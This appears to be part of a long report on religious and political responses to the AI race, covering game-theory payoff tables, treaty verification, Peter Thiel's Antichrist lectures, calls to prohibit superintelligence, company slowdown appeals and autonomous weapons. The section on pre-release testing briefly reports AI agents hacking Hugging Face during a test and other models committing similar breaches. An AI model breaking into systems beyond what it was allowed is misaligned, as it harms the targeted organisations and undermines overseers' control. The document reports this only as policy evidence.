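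The argument that slowing down gives a rival an advantage applies only to a country that slows down alone. If both countries slowed by the same amount, neither would gain on the other. Pope Leo has asked political leaders and AI companies to sit down and talk, and has called for effective international institutions.

The obvious worry about a treaty on AI is cheating, so it couldn't rely on goodwill. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to detect it. In 2018 the Vatican and Beijing made an agreement on choosing Catholic bishops, but in 2023 Chinese authorities moved a bishop to Shanghai without the pope's approval. Pope Francis accepted the appointment three months later. Critics thought this showed that Beijing could break its word without consequences, while defenders thought an imperfect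 agreement was better than two rival churches.

Inspection has worked for other weapons. Under the treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. The largest AI training runs also leave traces, because they need warehouses of chips and as much electricity as a city. But unlike a missile, a training run can shrink when somebody finds a more efficient method, which would make it harder to detect.

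Trump himself has shown some faith in verification. WORLD's *Trump calls out UN and praises own peacemaking* reports that he told the United Nations in 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI verification system to help stop research on biological weapons. A government that expects AI to help detect secret biological weapons laboratories can't easily argue that data centres are impossible to monitor.

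### The choice in numbers

Martin reports that the leading American companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down if it could be sure that the others wouldn't take advantage. The same model fits two countries, each of which can race or slow down. The scores in the table below are invented, and a higher score means a country does better.

| | China slows | China races |
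|---|---|---|
| US slows | US 6, China 6 | US 0, China 8 |
| US races | US 8, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China slows, America gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. America therefore does better by racing whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so it races too. Each gets 2, although each would have got 6 if both had slowed.

This is the most persuasive form of the argument for racing. It doesn't require either government to be greedy or stupid. A promise to slow down wouldn't help by itself, because each would do better by breaking it. Inspection could help if the countries face the choice repeatedly. Suppose America cheats for a year, China finds out and both go back to racing. America gains 2 points in the first year and then loses 4 in every year that follows. Cheating therefore leaves America worse off, unless one year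 of it is enough to win for good. The second premise matters here too, because the longer the winner's power would last, the faster inspectors have to be.

The first table leaves out the possibility that a racing country builds a system it can't control. Suppose each country that races has a separate 10 per cent chance of doing so, and that if either does, both countries score minus 100. A country that races alone now has a 90 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, which averages minus 2.8. The country that slowed down scores 0 if the other keeps control and minus 100 if it doesn't, which averages minus 10. If both race, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent, and each averages about minus 17.4.

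| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | US 6, China 6 | US −10, China −2.8 |
| US races | US −2.8, China −10 | US −17.4, China −17.4 |

America's best choice is now to slow down, whatever China does. If China slows, America gets 6 by slowing and minus 2.8 by racing. If China races, America gets minus 10 by slowing and minus 17.4 by racing, because a second reckless laboratory nearly doubles the chance of disaster. In this game, the answer to Vance's question is that America would be in a bad position if it paused and China didn't, but joining the race would make it worse.

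The result depends on the numbers. With these scores, racing stops being the better choice when the risk for each racing country reaches about 2 per cent; well below that, racing is still better. If a disaster takes away only 20 points instead of 100, the change comes between 7 and 9 per cent. Anyone who thinks the danger is a hoax, as Trump has said it is, is in effect still using the first table and, on its scores, is right to race.

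The argument also depends on whether the second country adds to the danger. If all the laboratories use such similar methods that either every system is controllable or none is, a country that joins a race already under way adds no risk. With the same 10 per cent chance, its average outcome is minus 8.2 if it races and minus 10 if it holds back, so it should race if its rival races and slow down if its rival slows down. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries want to slow down together, and each needs only to be confident that the other will. An American who believed that American laboratories were much more careful than Chinese ones, and that getting there first would stop the Chinese from trying, could go further and argue that racing *reduces* the total risk. For someone who takes the danger seriously, that is probably the best case for racing, but it needs evidence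 that a laboratory in a hurry stays careful.

Diplomats would have a different job in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma they need inspectors and penalties, because both sides understand the situation perfectly and want to cheat anyway. In the second game a government that understands the danger doesn't want to cheat, so just showing a rival the evidence helps a great deal. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for something like this on the day of Trump's speech. He said that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

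### "No alternative" and false realism

The evangelicals who wrote to Trump in 2025 told him, "There is no alternative. We must win." In *Magnifica Humanitas* (paragraphs 185 to 188 and 204 to 205), Leo attacks the belief that rivalry is necessary, including the claim that there is "no alternative", as "false realism". He may not have had the letter in mind, since politicians have used the phrase for decades, most famously Margaret Thatcher in defence of free markets.

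The two texts contradict each other less directly than their matching words suggest. The signers say that there is no alternative to winning, but that victory must not come at any cost. Leo objects to the idea that competition for dominance is simply how the world is. A signer could agree with him that nations have choices and still maintain that winning is the only acceptable one. But "no alternative" would then be the conclusion of an argument about consequences, which the signers should give the president and which their letter doesn't contain.

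If the phrase were literally true, it would also undermine the rest of the letter. Nobody deserves praise or blame for doing what he can't avoid. The signers praise Trump as a leader God has chosen for this moment and urge him to act responsibly. Both make sense only if he could do otherwise.

The payoff tables help to show how this realism could be false. In the first table, a country acting alone has no better choice than racing, but two countries that can check on each other do. If the second table is closer to the truth, racing isn't realistic, because the supposed realist has left out the largest number in it. Expectations alone can also do damage. In the assurance game, two governments that each believe the other is bound to race will both race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

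Christian political realism doesn't settle the matter for either side. Reinhold Niebuhr, the American theologian who did most to shape it, argued in 1932 that groups behave more selfishly than the individuals in them, so appeals to conscience rarely restrain a nation unless backed by power. A Niebuhrian would want inspectors before trusting a Chinese promise. But Niebuhr also applied the doctrine of sin to his own country, and spent much of the early Cold War warning Americans against believing in their own innocence. He would hardly have trusted the United States with unchallengeable power just because its intentions were good.

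Leo's critics can fairly ask what a government should do while its rival refuses to talk. In the first table, the country that slows alone gets nothing, and a president who accepted that result would be failing the people who depend on him. Catholics faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1982 John Paul II judged that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, but not as an end in itself, and the American bishops adopted the same condition a year later. By analogy, a Catholic official might support keeping pace with China for now, as long as the government was honestly trying to reach an agreement. But a temporary position can last for decades. Pope Francis decided in 2017 that even possessing nuclear weapons deserved condemnation, after 35 years in which the condition had constrained governments very little.

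Hyams also uses the nuclear comparison, and is half right. He points out that after the Soviet bomb of 1949, America didn't hand nuclear technology to private companies and remove all the rules. That is a fair rebuke to people who want AI companies to race without regulation. But America did race, and by the late 1960s it had more than 30,000 warheads. Most of the important treaties came after the world had nearly gone to war over Cuba in 1962.

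### Peter Thiel's argument from the Antichrist

Most opponents of restraint cite China or the economy, but Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, cites the Bible. He has lectured in San Francisco, in Rome in March 2026 and in Nashville that autumn on the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is a deceiver who will gain great power before the end of the world. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that at the closed-door Nashville talks, Thiel presented AI regulation as a step towards a "one world government" and accused Barack Obama and the pope of seizing on AI's unpopularity.

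Thiel argues that an Antichrist who wants to rule the world has to persuade people to give up their freedom, and that fear is the best way to do it. In his San Francisco lectures of 2025, he suggested that the modern Antichrist would talk constantly about catastrophe and offer to prevent it by stopping science. He gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. He often cites the First Letter to the Thessalonians, where Paul warns that destruction will come suddenly while people are saying "peace and safety". Stopping AI everywhere would require authority over every country and every large computer. On Thiel's view, campaigners who ask for this are helping to create the power the Antichrist would use, even if they don't intend to.

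An atheist can take part of this seriously. A body strong enough to stop anyone on earth from training a dangerous model would be strong enough to do other things, and people might never be able to get rid of it. Thiel can also draw on papal statements. Benedict XVI wrote in 2009 that the world urgently needed a "true world political authority", although he wanted it limited by law and subsidiarity (the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to take them well).

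Thiel mistakenly treats every international limit as a step to world government. Inspectors from the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons visit factories in dozens of countries, and those countries still have their own parliaments, taxes and armies. A treaty under which Washington and Beijing inspected each other's data centres would leave two rival powers, while a race that ended in lasting dominance would leave one. Anybody who fears a single ruler of the world should therefore fear that dominance, which is the second premise of the argument for racing, at least as much as a treaty.

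The Bible gives him limited support. The word "Antichrist" appears only in the letters of John, which apply it to anyone who denies that Jesus is the Christ and say that many antichrists have already come. John doesn't mention governments or technology, so readers have to bring in other passages, such as the one in Revelation about a beast whose mark people need before they can buy or sell. Christians have been matching these passages to their enemies for centuries, with little success. Luther and many later Protestants were sure that the Antichrist was the pope.

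Religious writers have mostly treated the lectures as politics in religious language. In *The Antichrist?* (Evangelicals Now, 2026), Leonardo de Chirico describes Thiel as the would-be thinker of a movement that mixes ideas about the end times with "post-democratic and plutocratic political narratives", and in the headline he advises readers not to ask Thiel about the Antichrist. Ventureyra (2026), in *Why Is Peter Thiel so Preoccupied With the Antichrist?* for the conservative Catholic magazine Crisis, calls him a sort of end-time prophet from "the most unlikely quarter". When Thiel took the lectures to Rome, the pope's AI adviser responded with talk of fire and a stake, according to Universal Life Church Monastery's *Why Some Catholics Want Peter Thiel Burned at the Stake*.

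Other critics turn the argument on Thiel himself. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, written for Baptist News Global after the Nashville lectures, Smiley (2026) writes that Thiel made himself a leading candidate, with a fortune of $40 billion, political influence and technology that helps the state watch its citizens. Smiley is joking, but the point is serious. If the Antichrist needs the means to watch everybody, a company that sells them is at least as relevant as an activist who wants to stop a data centre. But Thiel's wealth doesn't make his argument wrong, and Christians who think he misuses John's letters shouldn't do the same to criticise him.

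Thiel may hold the argument less firmly than his critics assume. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) quotes a reporter who attended the third and fourth Nashville lectures and had the impression that Thiel was "hedging his bets" about who the Antichrist might be.

### How the Trump administration has answered

The administration has been polite about religious teaching on AI and has not changed course because of it. In the Douthat interview of May 2025, Vance said that the American government wasn't equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and that the Church was. A year later he told NBC News that he had read only "bits and pieces" of the encyclical but that what he had read "sounds very profound", America Magazine (2026) reported. In remarks about the encyclical quoted by The Dialog, he said that Trump wants to win "the AI race against all other countries in the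 world". He said the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation and thought it had found the right balance.

This is close to the evangelical position of racing within limits, except that the administration sets the limits. Vance's earlier position was further from the evangelical one. Christopher Hale, a Catholic commentator, reminded PBS viewers that in February 2025 the vice president had gone to Europe to ask for less talk about guardrails and more about innovation. Hale said that Leo, by contrast, was calling for regulation.

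In the spring of 2026, during a wider quarrel between Trump and the pope, Vance told Fox News that the Vatican should "stick to matters of morality" and leave American public policy to the president. The next day, according to PBS, he said he welcomed Leo's comments even when he disagreed. He wasn't talking about AI, but an official could use the same distinction to call the encyclical profound as moral teaching and ignore it as policy. But the argument for racing is itself a moral one, since it ends with the word "wrong". Whether a country may risk other people's lives to stay ahead of a rival is a moral question, so a pope who kept strictly to morality would still have to answer it.

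Trump has responded mainly to the industry's warnings and said less about the churches'. Roytburg reports that in the post dismissing the danger as a hoax, Trump wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. In his September speech, he told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reports his promise to keep racing for undisputed leadership. He did say that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes his main argument against people who warn about AI, which is that the "very same people" had predicted death from global warming within 12 years.

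They mostly aren't the same people. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the UN Security Council's members as makers of the technology, with a commercial interest in calling it safe. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for good evidence before believing the next warning, and churches that have lived through many predictions of the end of the world should know this especially well. But past false alarms aren't evidence that a particular system is under control.

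More than 20 countries, most of them European, had just called for binding safety measures, and neither the United States nor China joined them. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, reported Trump's refusal without criticism, perhaps because Beijing hadn't signed either. Days later, Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. According to Winfield, Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control" and Trump dismissed calls for regulation, but the two agreed to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security.

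Such a mechanism would let each government learn when the other's systems had gone wrong, without slowing anybody down. That kind of evidence could persuade both that they are playing the second game and not the first.

Parts of Congress have been friendlier to the encyclical than the White House has. Three months after the encyclical's publication, McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, reported that it was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. A congressman from Silicon Valley has constituents who would lose money in a slowdown, so he took a greater political risk by endorsing the encyclical than the vice president did by complimenting it. Endorsing a call to end the competition for dominance is still a much smaller step than voting to limit it.

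## Calls to prohibit or slow superintelligence

People who want governments to limit the most powerful AI make five different demands, because they disagree about what to forbid and for how long. The mildest demand would barely slow the AI race, but journalists tend to call any of the five a "ban" or a "pause".

| Demand | What developers would have to do | When the limit would end |
|---|---|---|
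| Permanent ban | Never build superintelligence | Never |
| Conditional prohibition | Not build superintelligence yet | When stated conditions hold, however long that takes |
| Pause | Stop some or all advanced work | After a fixed time, or when governments call it off |
| Slower agreed pace | Keep working, but improve models more slowly, as their rivals do the same | When the agreement lapses |
| Tests before release | Get a government's approval before releasing a model | Separately for each model, when it passes |

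Suppose a company plans to start training next spring on a model that could turn out smarter than any human. Under either kind of prohibition, it can't start. Under a six-month pause, it starts in the autumn, whether or not anyone has learned to control the result. If governments have agreed on a slower pace, it trains a less capable model first. If they only require tests before release, the company starts as planned, and officials examine the model when the company wants to sell it.

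Several religious leaders have called for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, and a group in Rome made an early version of that demand. None of the main religious statements includes a call for a permanent ban.

### An appeal addressed to the pope

An independent roundtable issued "Fraternity in the Age of AI" on 12 September 2025, addressed to Pope Leo, global leaders and all people of good will. The full text is titled *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio, Belisario and colleagues, 2025). The papal adviser Paolo Benanti was scientific coordinator, and the other 17 drafters include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the musician will.i.am. The drafters say they come from many faiths, but most are known for work in science, technology or law rather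 than religion.

In the second of their eleven principles, they write that superintelligent AI "should not be allowed until there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, with clear public consent. In the same principle, they want the law to forbid uncontrollable systems unconditionally. The two demands are consistent because a superintelligence that met the first condition would be controllable.

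The drafters also call for a binding international treaty and an independent oversight body with enforcement powers to uphold their red lines. Their last principle is that nations and corporations must avoid "reckless races" toward ever more powerful systems, but an American official could reply that only other countries race recklessly. The eighth principle would be harder to get around. It says that no group or nation may monopolise AI's economic, medical, scientific and social benefits, so even a country that won the race carefully would break it by keeping those benefits to itself.

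### The Statement on Superintelligence and its two conditions

Forty days later, the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin names Benanti, Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Harari and will.i.am among the signers, so at least six people backed both texts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories.

The signers of the October statement want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public has given its strong "buy-in". The first condition is slightly stricter than the Fraternity appeal's, which uses "can" instead of "will". Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry will use it, which would satisfy the appeal's condition but not the statement's.

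Supporters of the statement disagree about what to call it. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, while the Center for AI Safety calls it a moratorium. The proposal works as a ban until somebody finds out which tests would prove that people could control a superintelligence, because no developer could pass them before then. Russell's description would better suit a new drug, because a drug company knows which trials it has to run for approval.

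The statement's ban would become permanent if control turned out to be impossible. In *God, Humanity and AI*, a commentary for the religious-freedom magazine *Liberty*, Jones (2025) argues that superhuman autonomous systems would be uncontrollable "by nature". A Christian who agrees with Jones and signs the statement is in practice asking for a permanent ban, though the wording would still let scientists show that control is possible.

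The second condition may also be hard to meet. The institute released a national poll of Americans alongside the statement, and Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. According to Transformer, that figure combines 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with 34 per cent who would allow it after confirmation that people could control it. So nearly half of the people whom the institute counted as wanting a conditional limit wanted a permanent one, and better science might not change their minds.

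Tegmark, the institute's chair, used the poll more loosely when he said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that 5 per cent supported the current state of unregulated development. The other 95 per cent probably include people with no opinion, and may include some who would like a fast race with a few rules. The poll also covered only the United States. Superintelligence would affect people in other countries too, and the signers don't say whose buy-in counts.

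The two evangelical signers quoted in the press release seem to want different things. Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". If he means that it is wrong in itself, a scientific consensus and a favourable poll wouldn't make it right, and he should want a permanent ban. Walter Kim warned against racing to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests he could accept it with the right ones. The statement's wording is somewhere between their comments.

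*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 includes much the same conditional prohibition. It also demands, among other things, off switches for powerful systems and legal liability for AI companies. Its endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the Blessed Mother Family Foundation and Organized Intelligence, which Jones describes as a Latter-day Saint project. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Progressive Democrats of America also endorsed it.

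A long list of demands makes it easier to build a coalition but harder to tell what each member cares about. A union may have endorsed the declaration because of jobs, and a family foundation because of chatbots for children, without either having thought much about superintelligence. The October statement is a single sentence, so no one can have signed it because of some other demand.

### Tests before release

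In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies sent him a letter requesting less than a prohibition. According to Axios' *Scoop*, they want "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems before companies deploy them, and they compare AI to nuclear systems and aviation. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter. Axios names no clergy among the signers. Steve Bannon signed both this letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. These positions are consistent, since someone who wants a prohibition can also ask for testing if they think Trump is unlikely to grant more.

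The demand has an important gap, because a model can do harm before its release. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) mentions that AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026. Christian's *Security issues show AI needs greater human oversight, say Catholic experts* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 July that its own models had committed similar breaches. An official who tests a model just before it goes on sale will be too late to prevent such an accident.

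Government approval also needs a fair procedure. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models on national security grounds. Christian reports in *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI* that the company said it would withdraw both models from all users. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and said this order didn't meet that standard. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University, thought it "better to be safe than sorry" but also worried about government overreach. Without published standards, a president could use the power that Trump's allies want him to have against companies he dislikes.

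In Britain, 26 Church of England bishops sit in the House of Lords, where they can vote on such standards. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, was a member of the Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018. In December 2025 he supported a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems, and asked for minimum testing standards that companies would have to meet before releasing new models. Trump's allies asked for something similar five months later. Bishops in the Lords speak and vote as individuals, so Croft's position did not commit the other 25.

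### The World Council of Churches

The World Council of Churches, which has 356 mostly Protestant and Orthodox member churches with more than 580 million members, has asked for regulation without choosing any of the five demands. Its central committee, which governs it between assemblies, issued a statement on generative AI in June 2023. *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* (2023) reports that the committee invited member churches to press their governments for "appropriate regulatory regimes and accountability frameworks". That wording could cover anything from a complaints office to a ban. The committee also recognised that narrowly limited uses of AI were already proving useful.

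The World Council of Churches has since considered the race more directly. Its *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (2026) describes an online discussion of AGI and the competition between the United States and China, which more than 200 people attended in February 2026. Tegmark told them that asking whether people are for or against technology is like asking whether they are for or against fire. Antje Jackelén, a former archbishop of the Church of Sweden, asked who benefits from an advance in the short run and in the long run. Kenneth Mtata, a programme director at the council, recalled that church leaders who met in Stockholm in 1925 had already worried about machines reshaping work and cities. The council did not adopt a policy at the panel.

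Jackelén's question helps to explain why the council hasn't asked for a prohibition. Its officials write mostly about who owns AI and who profits from it. A consultation it held in South Korea in 2025 complained that technology was serving "the death-dealing logic of Empire", according to the World Council of Churches' *Faith communities issue urgent call to transform AI from profit to life*. In June 2026 the central committee's moderator, Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, criticised data corporations that had become like monopolies and offered ten theses on AI. *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the theses as neither simply condemning AI nor enthusiastically embracing it.

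The October statement would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Those conditions could be met even if a single American company owned the superintelligence and poor countries depended on that company. The prohibition would therefore do little for a church leader whose main concern is inequality. *AI accountability before or after the fact*, a World Council of Churches blog post and not a statement of the council, reports calls for a global moratorium, but only on selling and using systems that threaten human rights now, such as remote biometric recognition.

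### When AI companies asked for a slower pace

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called for "a meaningful slowdown or pause" in advanced AI development. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs its successor. Green told Christian that this could cause "values lock-in", because the first system's values would pass to every later system and people might no longer be able to change them. A church that objects to a few engineers choosing AI's values has good reason to worry about lock-in, since it could make an engineer's mistake permanent.

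More than 1,200 employees of several AI companies made a more cautious request on 28 July. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

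In September, the chief executives went further and called for a slowdown. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed. The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

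Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast", so he wanted a slower pace, not a pause. A slowdown is milder than a prohibition in that it would let companies reach superintelligence eventually. But it would immediately affect every advanced model, including those that could help doctors, while the October statement would not restrict such models. A pastor who wants new medicines soon and no superintelligence could reasonably support the prohibition and oppose the slowdown.

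The Catholics who responded to the companies' appeals mostly welcomed them. Matthew Sanders, who in 2025 had seen no point in a papal call for a halt, told Christian that the warnings were "reasonable" and "overdue". Green said people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgement. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, thought Anthropic's June appeal was in line with Pope Leo's call to disarm AI. He said a pause would let society think about what AI should and shouldn't do, according to National Catholic Register's *Anthropic Urges ‘Pause’ or ‘Slowdown’ of AI Development After Leo’s Encyclical*.

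These replies are weaker evidence of what churches think than they may appear. Sanders runs an AI company, Camosy has worked with Anthropic on ethical questions and Green belongs to a Vatican working group on AI. They know the subject well, but none of them speaks for a church. The American bishops responded more slowly. Four days after Amodei's essay, *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reported that the bishops had set up a task force and were meeting technology leaders and lawmakers.

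In *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), Joseph Hutchinson, who leads a Baptist church of about 150 people in Orangeburg, South Carolina, said that people were more anxious about AI than about anything else in his roughly 50 years of preaching. He preached that "AI wants to be God" and linked it to the Book of Revelation. A congregation that hears this may well support a ban, but it may also conclude that the end of the world is coming whatever Congress does.

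### Can one person want to win the race and sign a prohibition?

In a May 2025 letter, Moore helped tell President Trump that America must win the AI race. In October he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. He doesn't seem to think he changed his mind, since his October comment repeats almost word for word the letter's sentence favouring tools for curing diseases over machines nobody can control.

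Wanting to win the AI race is compatible with wanting a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would remove one way of winning and leave the rest of the competition in place. Hardin takes this view too, writing that the signers want secure innovation with controllable tools and are not trying to slow AI development. But the ban has to be enforced against every country. A country that learns a rival is building superintelligence, and that nobody will stop it, may have to choose between winning the race and observing the ban.

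The equivalent for AI would be China continuing to work on superintelligence after America had stopped. Anyone who believes there is no alternative to winning would then have to build it too, and so could not stand by the October statement, which would require waiting for the scientists and the public. Moore's comment suggests that he would wait, because a rival's wrongdoing doesn't make an immoral act right. If so, the race he wants America to win can only be a race for better tools.

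Another signer might say that America should stop only if China does. That is a reasonable position, but it amounts to supporting a treaty, which the October statement doesn't mention. The Fraternity appeal does call for a treaty, so it would suit this signer better, provided he could give up the hope that one nation will dominate.

### Do clergy know enough to ask for this?

A critic could ask what a bishop or a Baptist minister knows about training AI models. In OSV News' *Security issues show AI needs greater human oversight, say Catholic experts*, Sanders replies that the Church offers "the refusal to let responsibility be transferred onto the tool", not a technical control. This is a good defence of a bishop who says that companies must answer for what their models do, but it is less help to one who says that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, which is partly a technical claim.

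The wording of the prohibition provides a better defence. Its signers leave scientists to judge safety and the public to decide whether it wants superintelligence at all. A minister is as qualified as an engineer to have a view on whether superintelligence is wanted. But until there is a scientific consensus on safety, he still has to decide which experts to believe. Hardin writes that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years, but other researchers disagree.

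If the experts who signed are wrong about the date and superintelligence is still 50 years away, the prohibition would do little harm for now, because nobody could build what it forbids. If they are wrong about the danger, it could do a lot of harm, since people would wait years for cures that a safe machine could have found. The minister therefore doesn't need to be sure about the date, but he needs good reasons to believe in the danger. The companies' own warnings give him some, although a leading company may benefit if newcomers have to slow down.

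Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, considers the objection that the Church lacks the moral standing to advise on governing AI because it has at times governed itself badly. Hurley answers that Leo understands these failures and even thanks journalists for helping the Church to reform. The failures also support Amodei's call for independent auditors to check AI companies. Catholics know from painful experience that bishops who dealt privately with accusations of sexual abuse against their own priests often protected the institution, and that outsiders had to expose the abuse.

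### Could anyone check that a ban was working?

Superintelligence is harder to police than missiles, which inspectors can count, or very large data centres, which they can probably find. Campaigners define it by what a machine can do, and nobody can measure that until the machine is built, so a workable law would have to forbid an earlier step. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called in September 2026 for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. But an inspector looking at a company's servers might struggle to tell an AI that is designing its successor from one that is fixing ordinary software.

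Tests before release would be the easiest of the five demands to enforce, because a company can't sell a model to millions of people in secret. A slower pace may be the hardest, because governments would have to agree on how to measure progress, and a company could hide some of its progress by keeping its best model for its own use. China would also have a reason to refuse, since it would stay behind if both countries slowed down equally.

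The people who want a slowdown largely accept that nobody can manage it alone. Favaro and Clark said a slowdown would need a "global coordination mechanism" to stop bad actors from exploiting it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found much the same view across the industry. "Pacing the Frontier" calls on governments to start building the tools for coordination now. That is sensible, but the tools will arrive too late if they take five years to build and recursive self-improvement takes one.

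Governments could take some steps sooner. Aguirre wants every country to bar companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. A company that wanted European customers would then have to prove it had complied, so Europe wouldn't need to send inspectors to California. This would have little effect on a military laboratory, which has no customers to lose. Employees could also help, because a secret project to build superintelligence would probably need many skilled people. Close to 1,400 employees of the leading companies have already signed a public statement about the pace of their own work, though a Chinese engineer who spoke out would take a much greater risk.

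Some experts think the pope could help bring the rivals together, according to the National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the ‘AI Arms Race’?*. John Paul II set a precedent in December 1978, when Argentina and Chile were close to war over islands near Cape Horn. He sent a cardinal to both capitals, and the Vatican's mediation led to a treaty in 1984. But both countries were mostly Catholic, and each could easily see whether the other had put soldiers on an island. Leo would be dealing with a Chinese government that has no diplomatic relations with the Vatican, and he has no inspectors to send into data centres.

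## Machines and the decision to kill

Nearly all religious leaders who have written about war agree that a machine must not decide to kill a person, though they disagree about superintelligence and about racing China. Pope Francis warned in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", a statement quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Rabbis, Buddhists, Latter-day Saints and a Catholic monsignor told Congress much the same in April 2026. Even Vice President Vance, who worries about what China would do if America paused, has called for humans to keep making life-and-death decisions, according to a June letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

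An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision for each attack. Such weapons may already be in use. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, but Swissinfo found that the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm a case. Proof is hard to get because a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one a pilot steered.

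Churches took up the issue long before the recent letters on AI. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, which grew out of Catholic and Protestant peace groups, helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. In 2014, PAX and the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International started an interfaith declaration calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

### Would an accurate machine be acceptable?

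One reason for the rule is that machines will make mistakes. Critics cited by Swissinfo fear that a weapon may not be able to tell a combatant from a wounded soldier, whom the laws of war protect. The other is that killing is wrong unless a responsible person makes the decision, which would be true even if the machine never hit the wrong target.

Supporters of a rule usually give both reasons. When Representative Don Beyer proposed the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July 2026, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) quoted one supporter who complained of machines' "alarming propensity for error". It also quoted the Iraq veteran Naveed Shah, who said that taking a life carries a moral responsibility that soldiers must never hand to a machine.

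The two reasons support the same conclusion as long as machines make more mistakes than soldiers. But the American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could come to obey the laws of war better than people do, since they feel no fear or desire for revenge. Suppose he is right, and that of every 100 civilians near a battle, soldiers would mistake 10 for fighters and kill them, while a machine would do this to only 2. Reducing error would then be a reason to use the machine, and anyone who still preferred soldiers would be accepting eight more deaths for the sake of a principle.

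Only the argument from conscience remains, and it has to justify that sacrifice. Some people base it on the difficulty of assigning blame. If an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus, the programmer didn't pick the target, the commander couldn't foresee the attack and nobody can punish the machine. Legislators could solve this by making the commander legally responsible for every strike. The victims' families would then have someone to sue, but the commander still wouldn't have made the decision to kill.

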